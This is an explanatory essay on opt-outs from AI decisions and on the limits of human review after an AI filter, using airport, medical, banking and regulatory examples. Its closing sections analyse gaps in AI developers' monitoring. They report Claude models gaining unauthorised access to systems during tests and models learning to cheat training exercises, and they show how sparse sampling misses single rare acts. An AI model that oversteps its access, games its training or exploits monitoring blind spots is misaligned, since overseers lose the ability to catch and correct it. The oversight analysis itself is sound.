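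*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) reports a survey of 420 travellers about trips between March 2024 and June 2025. The survey was run by the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI. More than half of the travellers (233) had seen no sign about the right to refuse a camera scan, and only four said that an officer had asked for their consent. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 could not tell. Of the 174 who did not ask, 83 had not known that they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, 35 felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences, and only eight gave none of these reasons.

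Refusing could also delay travellers. Twenty-seven described extra manual screening after they opted out, and one said it contributed to a missed flight. Others reported that officers told them the scan was mandatory or threatened to call the police. Ten noticed that the cameras pointed towards the line, so someone who refused could still appear in another traveller's photo.

The League recruited respondents through social media and newsletters, as part of a campaign that also told people about the right to refuse, so the share who asked to opt out is probably far higher than among travellers in general. People with bad experiences also had more reason to respond. The survey can't show how many travellers refuse, but it is decent evidence of what stops people from refusing. Many respondents had not known at the checkpoint that they had a choice, even though they cared enough about face scans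 to fill in a questionnaire.

### What became of the American right to a human alternative

In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for automated systems. Its fifth principle is that people should be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach a person if a system fails or they want to contest its result. The alternative should be accessible and effective, with trained staff and no unreasonable burden on the people who use it. This is close to the requirements listed above, but the Blueprint was non-binding guidance.

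In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, required them to let people opt out of AI decisions that affected their rights, where practicable. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. The Biden administration gave airport face scans as an example, and promised that travellers could refuse them without being delayed or losing their place in line.

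President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January 2025, and in April the budget office issued new rules. These still call for human review and appeals in high-impact cases but no longer require an opt-out. The Blueprint was never law, so it did not have to be repealed, and it is now a historical document.

The requirement did not guarantee equal treatment even while it was in force. In March 2025, a traveller in the survey asked to opt out at the Las Vegas airport. The officer closed the lane, kept the traveller waiting for about ten minutes and suggested "just allowing the photo next time". Another officer at the same airport that month told a traveller "That's fine" and checked the licence by hand.

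The TSA still lets travellers refuse face scans, but this option depends heavily on the agency's own policy. Buolamwini and colleagues note that a government directive on overseeing the programme disappeared from the Department of Homeland Security's website in February 2025. A Senate bill that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes would allow face scans only for travellers who opt in, so people who had never seen a sign would get the human check by default.

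### Switches, forms and defaults

Turning AI off for one person can be easy. GI Genius, a program that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, stays off until the doctor activates it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). If a patient refuses the program, the doctor leaves it off.

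Keeping a human path open is harder if an outside company runs the software, as in the English X-ray trial, where hospitals sent images to the supplier's cloud. Online advertising is a poor model for handling refusals. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond the Checkbox* explains that when someone opts out, companies often share the data anyway, with a flag marking the refusal. A hospital that copied this method would send the X-ray of a patient who had refused to the supplier and trust it not to analyse the image. It would be safer to hold the image back, and to require the supplier by contract to delete anything staff send by mistake.

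The opt-out form can also be an obstacle. In *Good Luck Opting Out*, Kraczon and Sherman (2026), who work with the American advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), examined how 38 companies let people refuse the sale or sharing of their data. Fifteen of the companies were data brokers, which trade in personal information. They found eight manipulative patterns. Some companies did not clearly link to the form from their homepage or privacy policy, and others made people submit several forms, log in or even pay for a subscription before they could opt out.

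These opt-outs concern data, not AI decisions, and a hospital has less to gain than a data broker from keeping people's data. But a form that is hard to find will deter patients whatever the hospital's motive. Kraczon and Sherman also recommend regular checks that companies still honour old requests. A hospital would need the same checks, for instance after moving its records to a new supplier's system.

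Few people use even a simple opt-out if they have to find it themselves. Website owners can ask AI companies not to train models on their pages, usually with a line in a robots.txt file, which automated programs are supposed to read before they collect anything. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined about 3.4 million sites in five European countries. When a website platform added this request by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on.

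Defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% on the lists for Poland, Hungary and Germany. The Slovak figure is probably too high, because Lawenda compiled the list from a crawler's records, which missed many sites that block that crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, the share was 30%.

The number of opt-outs is a poor measure of what people want. Many Czech shop owners may not know that their own site carries an opt-out request, and many German owners whose sites don't have one might welcome it. A hospital also can't plan its staffing from past refusals, because a clearer notice could lead many more people to refuse.

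### Why a separate team is slow or expensive

In a hypothetical institution, 50 reviewers handle 240 cases an hour. Each case takes 10 minutes on average, with or without AI, so the reviewers are busy 80% of the time. People refuse AI in 2% of the cases, or 4.8 an hour. These cases would keep one reviewer busy 80% of the time, so the institution could assign one reviewer to them and leave the other 49 as busy as before.

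That sounds fair, but the refusers would wait far longer. With a single reviewer, the average wait is 40 minutes, as in the radiology example. For a shared team of 50, on the same assumptions, the formula is:

average wait = chance that all 50 are busy × 10 / (50 − 40)

On average, 40 of the 50 reviewers are busy. The chance that all 50 are busy at once is about 8.7%, according to the standard Erlang C formula, so the average wait is 0.087 minutes, or about five seconds.

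| Who handles the refusers' cases | Refusers who have to wait | Average wait | Staff cost per refuser's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 50 reviewers | 9% | 5 seconds | $12.50 |
| One separate reviewer | 80% | 40 minutes | $12.50 |
| Two separate reviewers | 23% | 2 minutes | $25.00 |

If there is only one reviewer, a difficult case holds up everyone behind it, whereas in a team of 50 the other 49 reviewers carry on. Relying on a single reviewer also means that the human path closes when that person is ill, and that waits are much less predictable. About one in 14 people who refuse the AI would wait more than two hours for the single reviewer, while almost nobody would wait five minutes for the shared team.

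A second reviewer solves most of this, but each reviewer will then be idle 60% of the time. The addition doubles the staff cost of each refuser's case and raises the institution's total staff bill by 2%. At a smaller institution with five reviewers and 24 cases an hour, an additional reviewer for the refusers would have about one case every two hours. At $60 an hour, each of those cases would cost $125 in staff time, and the total staff bill would rise by 20%.

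Waits for a separate team also rise sharply when cases take longer. If a case takes 12 minutes without AI instead of 10, the single reviewer is busy 96% of the time, and the average wait rises from 40 minutes to nearly five hours. In the shared team, the slower cases add only 0.4% to the total work.

It is therefore usually better to let any reviewer handle a refuser's case with the AI switched off. If AI sorts the other cases, the institution also needs a rule for placing the refuser's case in the queue, such as counting the cases ahead of it. Above all, every reviewer must be able to work without AI.

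### Whether staff keep the skill

The best-known evidence that people may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's quality is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths, then switched it on or off according to the date.

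*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that doctors come to rely on the software and pay less attention without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI.

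But something else may have caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the patients or an effect of the heavier workload. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

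Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, less than the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. The doctors' skill may have declined, with the software making up for only part of the loss. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the later detection rates both with and without AI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

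A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations in the first period and 30.0% in the last. The results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a modest decline, but hard to reconcile with one as large as in Poland.

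This is only partly reassuring, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last period. The Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without it, as doctors would in a hospital where a few patients refuse AI. Any loss of skill might last only as long as doctors keep using AI for other patients, but that is when patients who refuse it rely on those doctors' unaided skill.

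A Japanese study is closer to that situation, since its doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout. Its researchers report in *Reply to Henry and East* that detection without AI held up, with no evidence of lost skill. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, and doctors may have improved in that time for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, which its own researchers now describe as a source of hypotheses. So a serious loss of skill is plausible, but nobody has established it.

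Institutions can take precautions without waiting for an answer. In a 2025 letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a European position paper, also recommends practice without AI.

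How much practice people lose depends on what the AI does. Radiologists still read every scan when software only reorders their worklist, so they keep their skill. But a filter removes some cases from human review. If an underwriter sees only applicants with middling scores for five years, they will have had little recent practice with anyone else, yet a person who refuses scoring could be any kind of applicant.

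*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* reports a British survey in which one respondent asked about patients who refuse AI: "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" The same respondent thought professionals could be responsible for using AI only if they had a viable option not to. Another worried about radiologists losing the skill of reporting by hand. If doctors can no longer work without the software, they can't really decide to set it aside, even for a patient who has no objection to it. The survey had only 42 respondents, so it can't show how common such worries are.

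### Who pays for a path that few people use

A human path costs money that could help other people. In the invented institution, the second separate reviewer could otherwise handle about 9,600 ordinary cases a year. If the institution is a hospital with too few radiologists, everyone who accepts AI waits longer so that 2% of patients can avoid it. The hospital could charge the extra cost to patients who refuse AI, but that would be a penalty, and it would burden poor patients most.

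This objection is strong against a separate team but weaker against a shared one, which costs almost nothing extra if the work takes about as long without AI. As in breast screening, the institution needs staff who can work without the software anyway, in case it fails. The refusers' cases could give those staff some of the practice they need. Shared among 50 reviewers, the cases come to about four per reviewer in a 40-hour week, though nobody has tested whether that is enough practice.

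The objection becomes more serious as AI saves more time. Suppose that AI cuts the average case from 10 minutes of a reviewer's time to one. A hundred cases would take 100 minutes if everyone accepted AI. If two people refused, the total would rise to 118 minutes, and their cases would account for 17% of it. An institution might reasonably keep a full human path for decisions with serious consequences, and offer only a human review of the AI's result in other cases.

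## What a human reviewer can promise after a filter

Having a person review an AI's results costs less than keeping a full human alternative, and some organisations already promise that a human reviews every decision. That promise can be true even if AI determines most of the outcomes, because the organisation chooses what counts as a decision.

Suppose a bank uses software to check customers' payments for scams. The software holds any payment it flags, and an employee reviews the payment before the bank decides whether to block it. The bank can truthfully say that it never blocks a payment without human review, but the payments the software doesn't flag go through without one. A customer who has just sent their savings to a fraudster might see letting that payment through as a decision, even if the bank doesn't.

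### The most that reviewers can catch

The share of scams that the bank stops depends on the software and the staff together:

share caught = filter's sensitivity × reviewers' sensitivity

The filter's sensitivity is the share of scams that the software flags. The reviewers' sensitivity is the share of those flagged scams that they recognise. The share of all scams that the reviewers catch therefore can't exceed the filter's sensitivity, however good the reviewers are and however many the bank employs.

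Suppose the bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 10,000 are scams. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 50,000 payments in all.

| | Scams | Honest payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so a person looks | 8,000 | 42,000 | 50,000 |
| Unflagged, so nobody looks | 2,000 | 948,000 | 950,000 |

If the reviewers recognise 95% of the scams they see, they stop 7,600 and miss 400. Another 2,000 never reach them, so the system as a whole catches 76%, and five in six of the scams that succeed were never reviewed. Perfect reviewers would stop the 400 they now miss, but the 2,000 would still get through.

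The filter is still very useful. If the same staff looked at 50,000 payments chosen at random, they would find about 475 scams instead of 7,600. But the bank's customers could easily take "human review" to mean that the staff's 95% applies to every payment.

The bank can estimate how many scams the filter misses by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged payments. Scams make up about 0.21% of these payments (2,000 in 950,000), so a sample of 3,000 should contain about six. Checking that many adds only 6% to the reviewers' work, but the estimate is rough. Finding six would be consistent with anything from about 700 to 4,100 missed scams, which means the filter could be catching anywhere from 65% to 92% of all scams. A sample of 30,000 would narrow that range to between about 75% and 84%, but would take ten times as much extra work. Even if reviewers found no scams in a sample of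 3,000, the filter might still have missed as many as 950.

The 95% needs checking too, because about 16% of flagged payments are scams, compared with 1% of all payments, and reviewers may judge differently when they see so many. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility for mammograms. Sorting by AI can leave a radiologist with a list unusually rich in cancers, which may unconsciously change how suspicious an image has to look before the radiologist acts on it. The bank should therefore measure its reviewers on flagged payments. Only one in 475 unflagged payments is a scam, so staff who check those may stop expecting to find any.

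### Why triage has a different limit

If the filter only changed the order in which staff looked at payments, and staff eventually looked at all of them, its sensitivity would not limit how many scams they could find. They would recognise 95% of the 10,000 scams, or 9,500. The 2,000 that the filter failed to flag would wait longer for review, as unflagged scans do in a radiology queue.

A late review is sometimes no better than none. Recognising a scam doesn't get the money back once the fraudster has emptied the account it was paid into. A backlog can have the same effect. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and staff can read only 900, always taking the most urgent first, they may never reach the other 100. The software that ranks the cases removes none of them, but for those 100 people it works as a filter. A hospital that promises to read every scan should therefore also say how soon it will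 read them.

Reviewers may also read a case less carefully when the AI hasn't flagged it. Triage would then lower the reviewers' own sensitivity, which depends on how they respond to the AI in the cases they do see.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

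| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are alarming for anyone who relies on a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes. But they probably overstate the harm of wrong advice, because the experiment compares it with right advice, not with no advice. Some of the gap may come from right advice improving the readers' accuracy. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

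In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Without AI, the inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings. With the false marks, they did so in 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

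Experience helped in both studies, but it protected the most experienced readers completely in one and only partly in the other. The numbers in the aneurysm study imply just three readers at each level, far too few to show that experts are immune. Five radiology societies were more cautious in 2024, warning in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that over-reliance can weaken people's ability to oversee AI.

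The effect extends beyond radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that people defer more when the AI's answer is hard to check. Showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

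A change of mind after seeing AI output can also be a good sign. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their mammogram ratings. They said they had overlooked something the AI pointed out about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than themselves. But when residents changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. An organisation can't distinguish between these reasons by counting how often its reviewers agree with the software.

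Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without an LLM. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that the model had done well alone, so the physicians seem to have gained little from using it. The copilot study, a randomised simulation in which suggestions arrived while physicians were still gathering information, found a sign of over-reliance. Timing may partly explain this, since an early suggestion can influence which questions a doctor asks.

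If the bank's reviewers rely too heavily on the software, the people most at risk are the senders of the 42,000 honest payments it flagged. If reviewers accepted one in ten of these false flags, the bank would block 4,200 honest payments. The bank could reduce this number by making reviewers form their own view first, as the NHS programme for chest scans did. This would not help the 2,000 scammed customers whose payments no reviewer saw.

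### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for it in some form. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
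2. Research suggests that people are generally bad at this, and telling them to use their judgement doesn't make them much better.
3. The policies therefore make algorithms look safe without making them safe. Agencies can adopt tools that they would otherwise have to reject, and blame the staff who operate them when things go wrong.

The filter makes Green's argument stronger, because the argument then applies even when reviewers are excellent. A regulator might be uneasy about software that misses a fifth of all scams, but approve it because trained staff will review the flags. Those staff can't catch scams that were never flagged, so the regulator is relying on a safeguard against a different problem, false alarms.

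Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan before the agency went ahead. This resembles the case for public control but puts more weight on evidence.

Some evidence favours human review. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed difficult cases with or without help from AMIE, an LLM. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented findings or facts. Cardiologists usually noticed these, and assessments made with AMIE contained fewer errors overall than those made without it. The conditions were nearly ideal for a reviewer, because no filter came between the cardiologist and the patient's case, and AMIE tended to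 correct itself when a cardiologist questioned it.

A larger trial tested a system that does select patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that researchers randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to ordinary care or to care in which an AI read their electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If the AI predicted a high risk of death, it warned the patient's physician. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. Most of the benefit went to patients the AI classified as high risk.

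That AI must have missed some patients as well. But patients without a warning still had a physician, so the flag added attention for some patients without reducing it for others. The trial also counted deaths among all patients in both groups, flagged or not. An organisation that only counted how many warnings its physicians acted on could not have measured the benefit or noticed if unflagged patients were doing worse.

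These trials are evidence against the general claim that human review gives only the appearance of oversight. So is the lower rate of false accusations in Michigan when people worked with the unemployment system. The trials don't refute Green, who asks for this kind of evidence before an agency relies on oversight.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system is involved in an accident, the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

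One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice in handling the confusing situation that followed. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion was about those errors, but engineers and airlines had designed a job in which pilots mostly watched a machine and then had to take over at the most difficult moments.

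The bank's reviewers could end up in a similar position. Suppose they have 5,000 hours to look at 50,000 payments, or six minutes each. A manager makes the software more sensitive, and it flags 100,000 instead. With the same staff, each payment gets three minutes, and the reviewers will probably miss more scams. If the bank investigates, the file on each mistake will name a reviewer but won't mention the manager's new setting.

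Patients want a physician behind the result, and a radiologist with enough time, the original image and the power to disagree can fairly take responsibility for a reading. Elish's argument better supports matching blame to the control a person actually had than clearing reviewers of all responsibility. A reviewer has no control over a case that the filter never passed on, so responsibility for it should lie with whoever chose the software and its settings.

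### Whether the rules reach unseen cases

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, although its duties have not begun yet. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
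- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output in a particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Software that filters job applications is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. If a recruiter receives 1,000 applications and the software forwards 50, Article 14 should ensure that the recruiter can reverse any of the 950 rejections. But it doesn't explicitly require anyone to look at them, so the recruiter would first have to suspect that a good candidate was among them. The duty to watch for malfunctions comes closer to requiring a check, because a filter that rejects good candidates is malfunctioning, and nobody can detect that from the 50 forwarded applications. It would be reasonable to interpret this as a duty to sample the rejections,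 but the article doesn't specify a method.

The Act's strictest human check has the same gap. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face on camera to a list, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Checking only positive matches is sensible if the main danger is arresting the wrong person, but the checkers learn nothing about the people the system failed to recognise.

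Data protection guidance, including the European guidelines, mostly concerns the quality of reviews that do take place. Britain's data protection regulator has warned in its AI guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review also describes how to reconsider a case that has already reached a reviewer.

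The 950 job applicants, like the loan applicants whose files no employee opened, may have a stronger claim under Article 22 than anyone the recruiter personally rejects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as another example of what the article covers. The scam victims have a weaker claim, because letting through a payment they requested hardly looks like a decision about them.

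Yu argues that a clinician in the loop provides oversight only if they can examine what the AI did, step in when necessary, and change, suspend or reverse the consequences. This is a good test when the doctor has the patient's file open. But if a filter selects which patients the doctor sees, the doctor can pass the test in every case they see while the patients who were filtered out still get no oversight.

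### AI companies that review what their monitors flag

AI developers depend on the same arrangement to supervise their own systems. Their employees use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and the agents do far more than people could check. A second AI therefore reads records of the agents' work and flags anything suspicious for staff to review.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system as of March 2026. After each session, the system checked the agents' work for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or the company's rules, and passed suspicious cases to people. It had by then analysed tens of millions of sessions over five months, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026). None triggered the most serious kind of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate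 alert that required human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

According to these second-hand figures, at most one session in 10,000 reached a person through a moderate alert. That might mean the agents behave very well, or the monitor misses a lot. Reviewers can't tell which from their own work, because either could produce so few alerts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, is likely to be mitigated. Monitoring is part of the argument. According to a security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic and well under 1% of others. A further automated step removes likely false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach researchers.

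Each step can only lose cases, so the bound applies again at each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors read half of all activity and flag 80% of the serious problems in it, the automated step keeps 90% of those, and the researchers recognise 95% of what remains. People then catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 34%, of all serious problems. The system misses about two thirds of them, even though the researchers are as good as the bank's reviewers.

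Random sampling is more likely to catch problems that happen often. If monitors read a random 1% of activity and recognise every problem they read, they have a 95% chance of catching a problem at least once if it occurs 300 times, but only a 1% chance if it occurs once. Anthropic argues in part that a model that behaved harmfully would probably do so repeatedly, and that its staff would then notice. This argument is reasonable for recurring problems but weaker for a single act with serious consequences.

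Anthropic's incidents show why the selection of cases matters. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It found these by scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this selection wrongly left out a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

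The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it still relied on an automated scan to choose the 2% of records for closer review, and on an AI to review them. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked what period, models and kinds of test the original records covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been only three incidents. Similar questions are worth asking whenever an organisation says how many cases it reviewed.

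Sometimes cases never enter the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and the outside contractors who rate their answers. A setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flags, so reviewers received nothing from about 133 million exchanges. The company later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to the security blog post. For eleven months, a reviewer who saw no flags from these conversations could not tell that the filter was off.

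People also misjudge flags that do reach them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's training exercises, because models can learn bad behaviour from exercises that reward cheating. People review the flags, and in some cases they dismissed correct ones as false alarms, so the faulty exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. This is the opposite of over-reliance. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It has also extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so the coverage figures from August may already be out of date.

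METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because of its safeguards. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

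METR's reviewers also worked after a filter. They based this review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted any of their text or stopped its publication. METR says this at the top of the review, and adds that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. This lets readers judge how much weight the review deserves, which most promises of human review don't allow.

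### What an honest assurance states

The bank could replace "we never block a payment without human review" with a statement that covers six things. The answers here use the example's invented figures.

| What to state | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the cases | Software, at a setting that the fraud department picked |
| Share that people saw | 50,000 of 1,000,000 payments, or 5% |
| Checks of the unflagged | Six scams in a random 3,000, which suggests 700 to 4,100 missed |
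| Time per case | Six minutes on average |
| Override rate | Reviewers released 85% of flagged payments |
| Power to stop the system | The head of the review team can suspend it |

When an organization reports the share of cases that people saw, the total should include every case that its promise appears to cover. A bank that left out payments from one of its apps, because the software didn't run there, could report a higher share while protecting fewer customers.

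Checks of unflagged cases are the most informative item and probably the one that organisations most often leave out. They have to be random, or at least include cases that the software rated safe. If the bank checked only payments that fell just short of being flagged, it would learn about its cut-off but not about scams the software can't detect at all. The bank should also state exactly what it tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, needed a correction three days later to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

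The bank should report the median time per case as well as the average, because the average may be six minutes even if reviewers spend 30 seconds on most payments and an hour on a few. It should report both again whenever it changes the software's setting.

The bank's 85% override rate mostly reflects a choice to flag many honest payments in order to catch more scams, so it isn't strong evidence that the software is bad. A rate of 1% could mean that the software is nearly always right or that the reviewers have given up disagreeing with it. To find out which, the bank could do what the mammogram researchers did and slip in some wrongly flagged cases with known answers. Reviewers who usually catch those errors are probably checking the other cases properly too.

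Figures from appeals are even less informative, as they are for social media platforms. Anthropic's transparency page lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. About one appeal in nine succeeded, overturning roughly 0.4% of the bans. The true rate of wrongful bans could be well above that, because many people who lose an account don't appeal. The figures also exclude misuse that the company failed to detect.

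The power to stop the system has to belong to someone who sees more than one case at a time. A reviewer who releases honest payments one by one may have no way to change the setting that keeps flagging them. In April 2026, when problems with its training exercises were appearing faster than it could fix them, Anthropic froze all changes to the exercises for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the exercises and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The bank would find such a pause harder because customers expect their payments to go through that day. It should say in advance whether, with the software off, it would hold payments for staff to check or let them all through.
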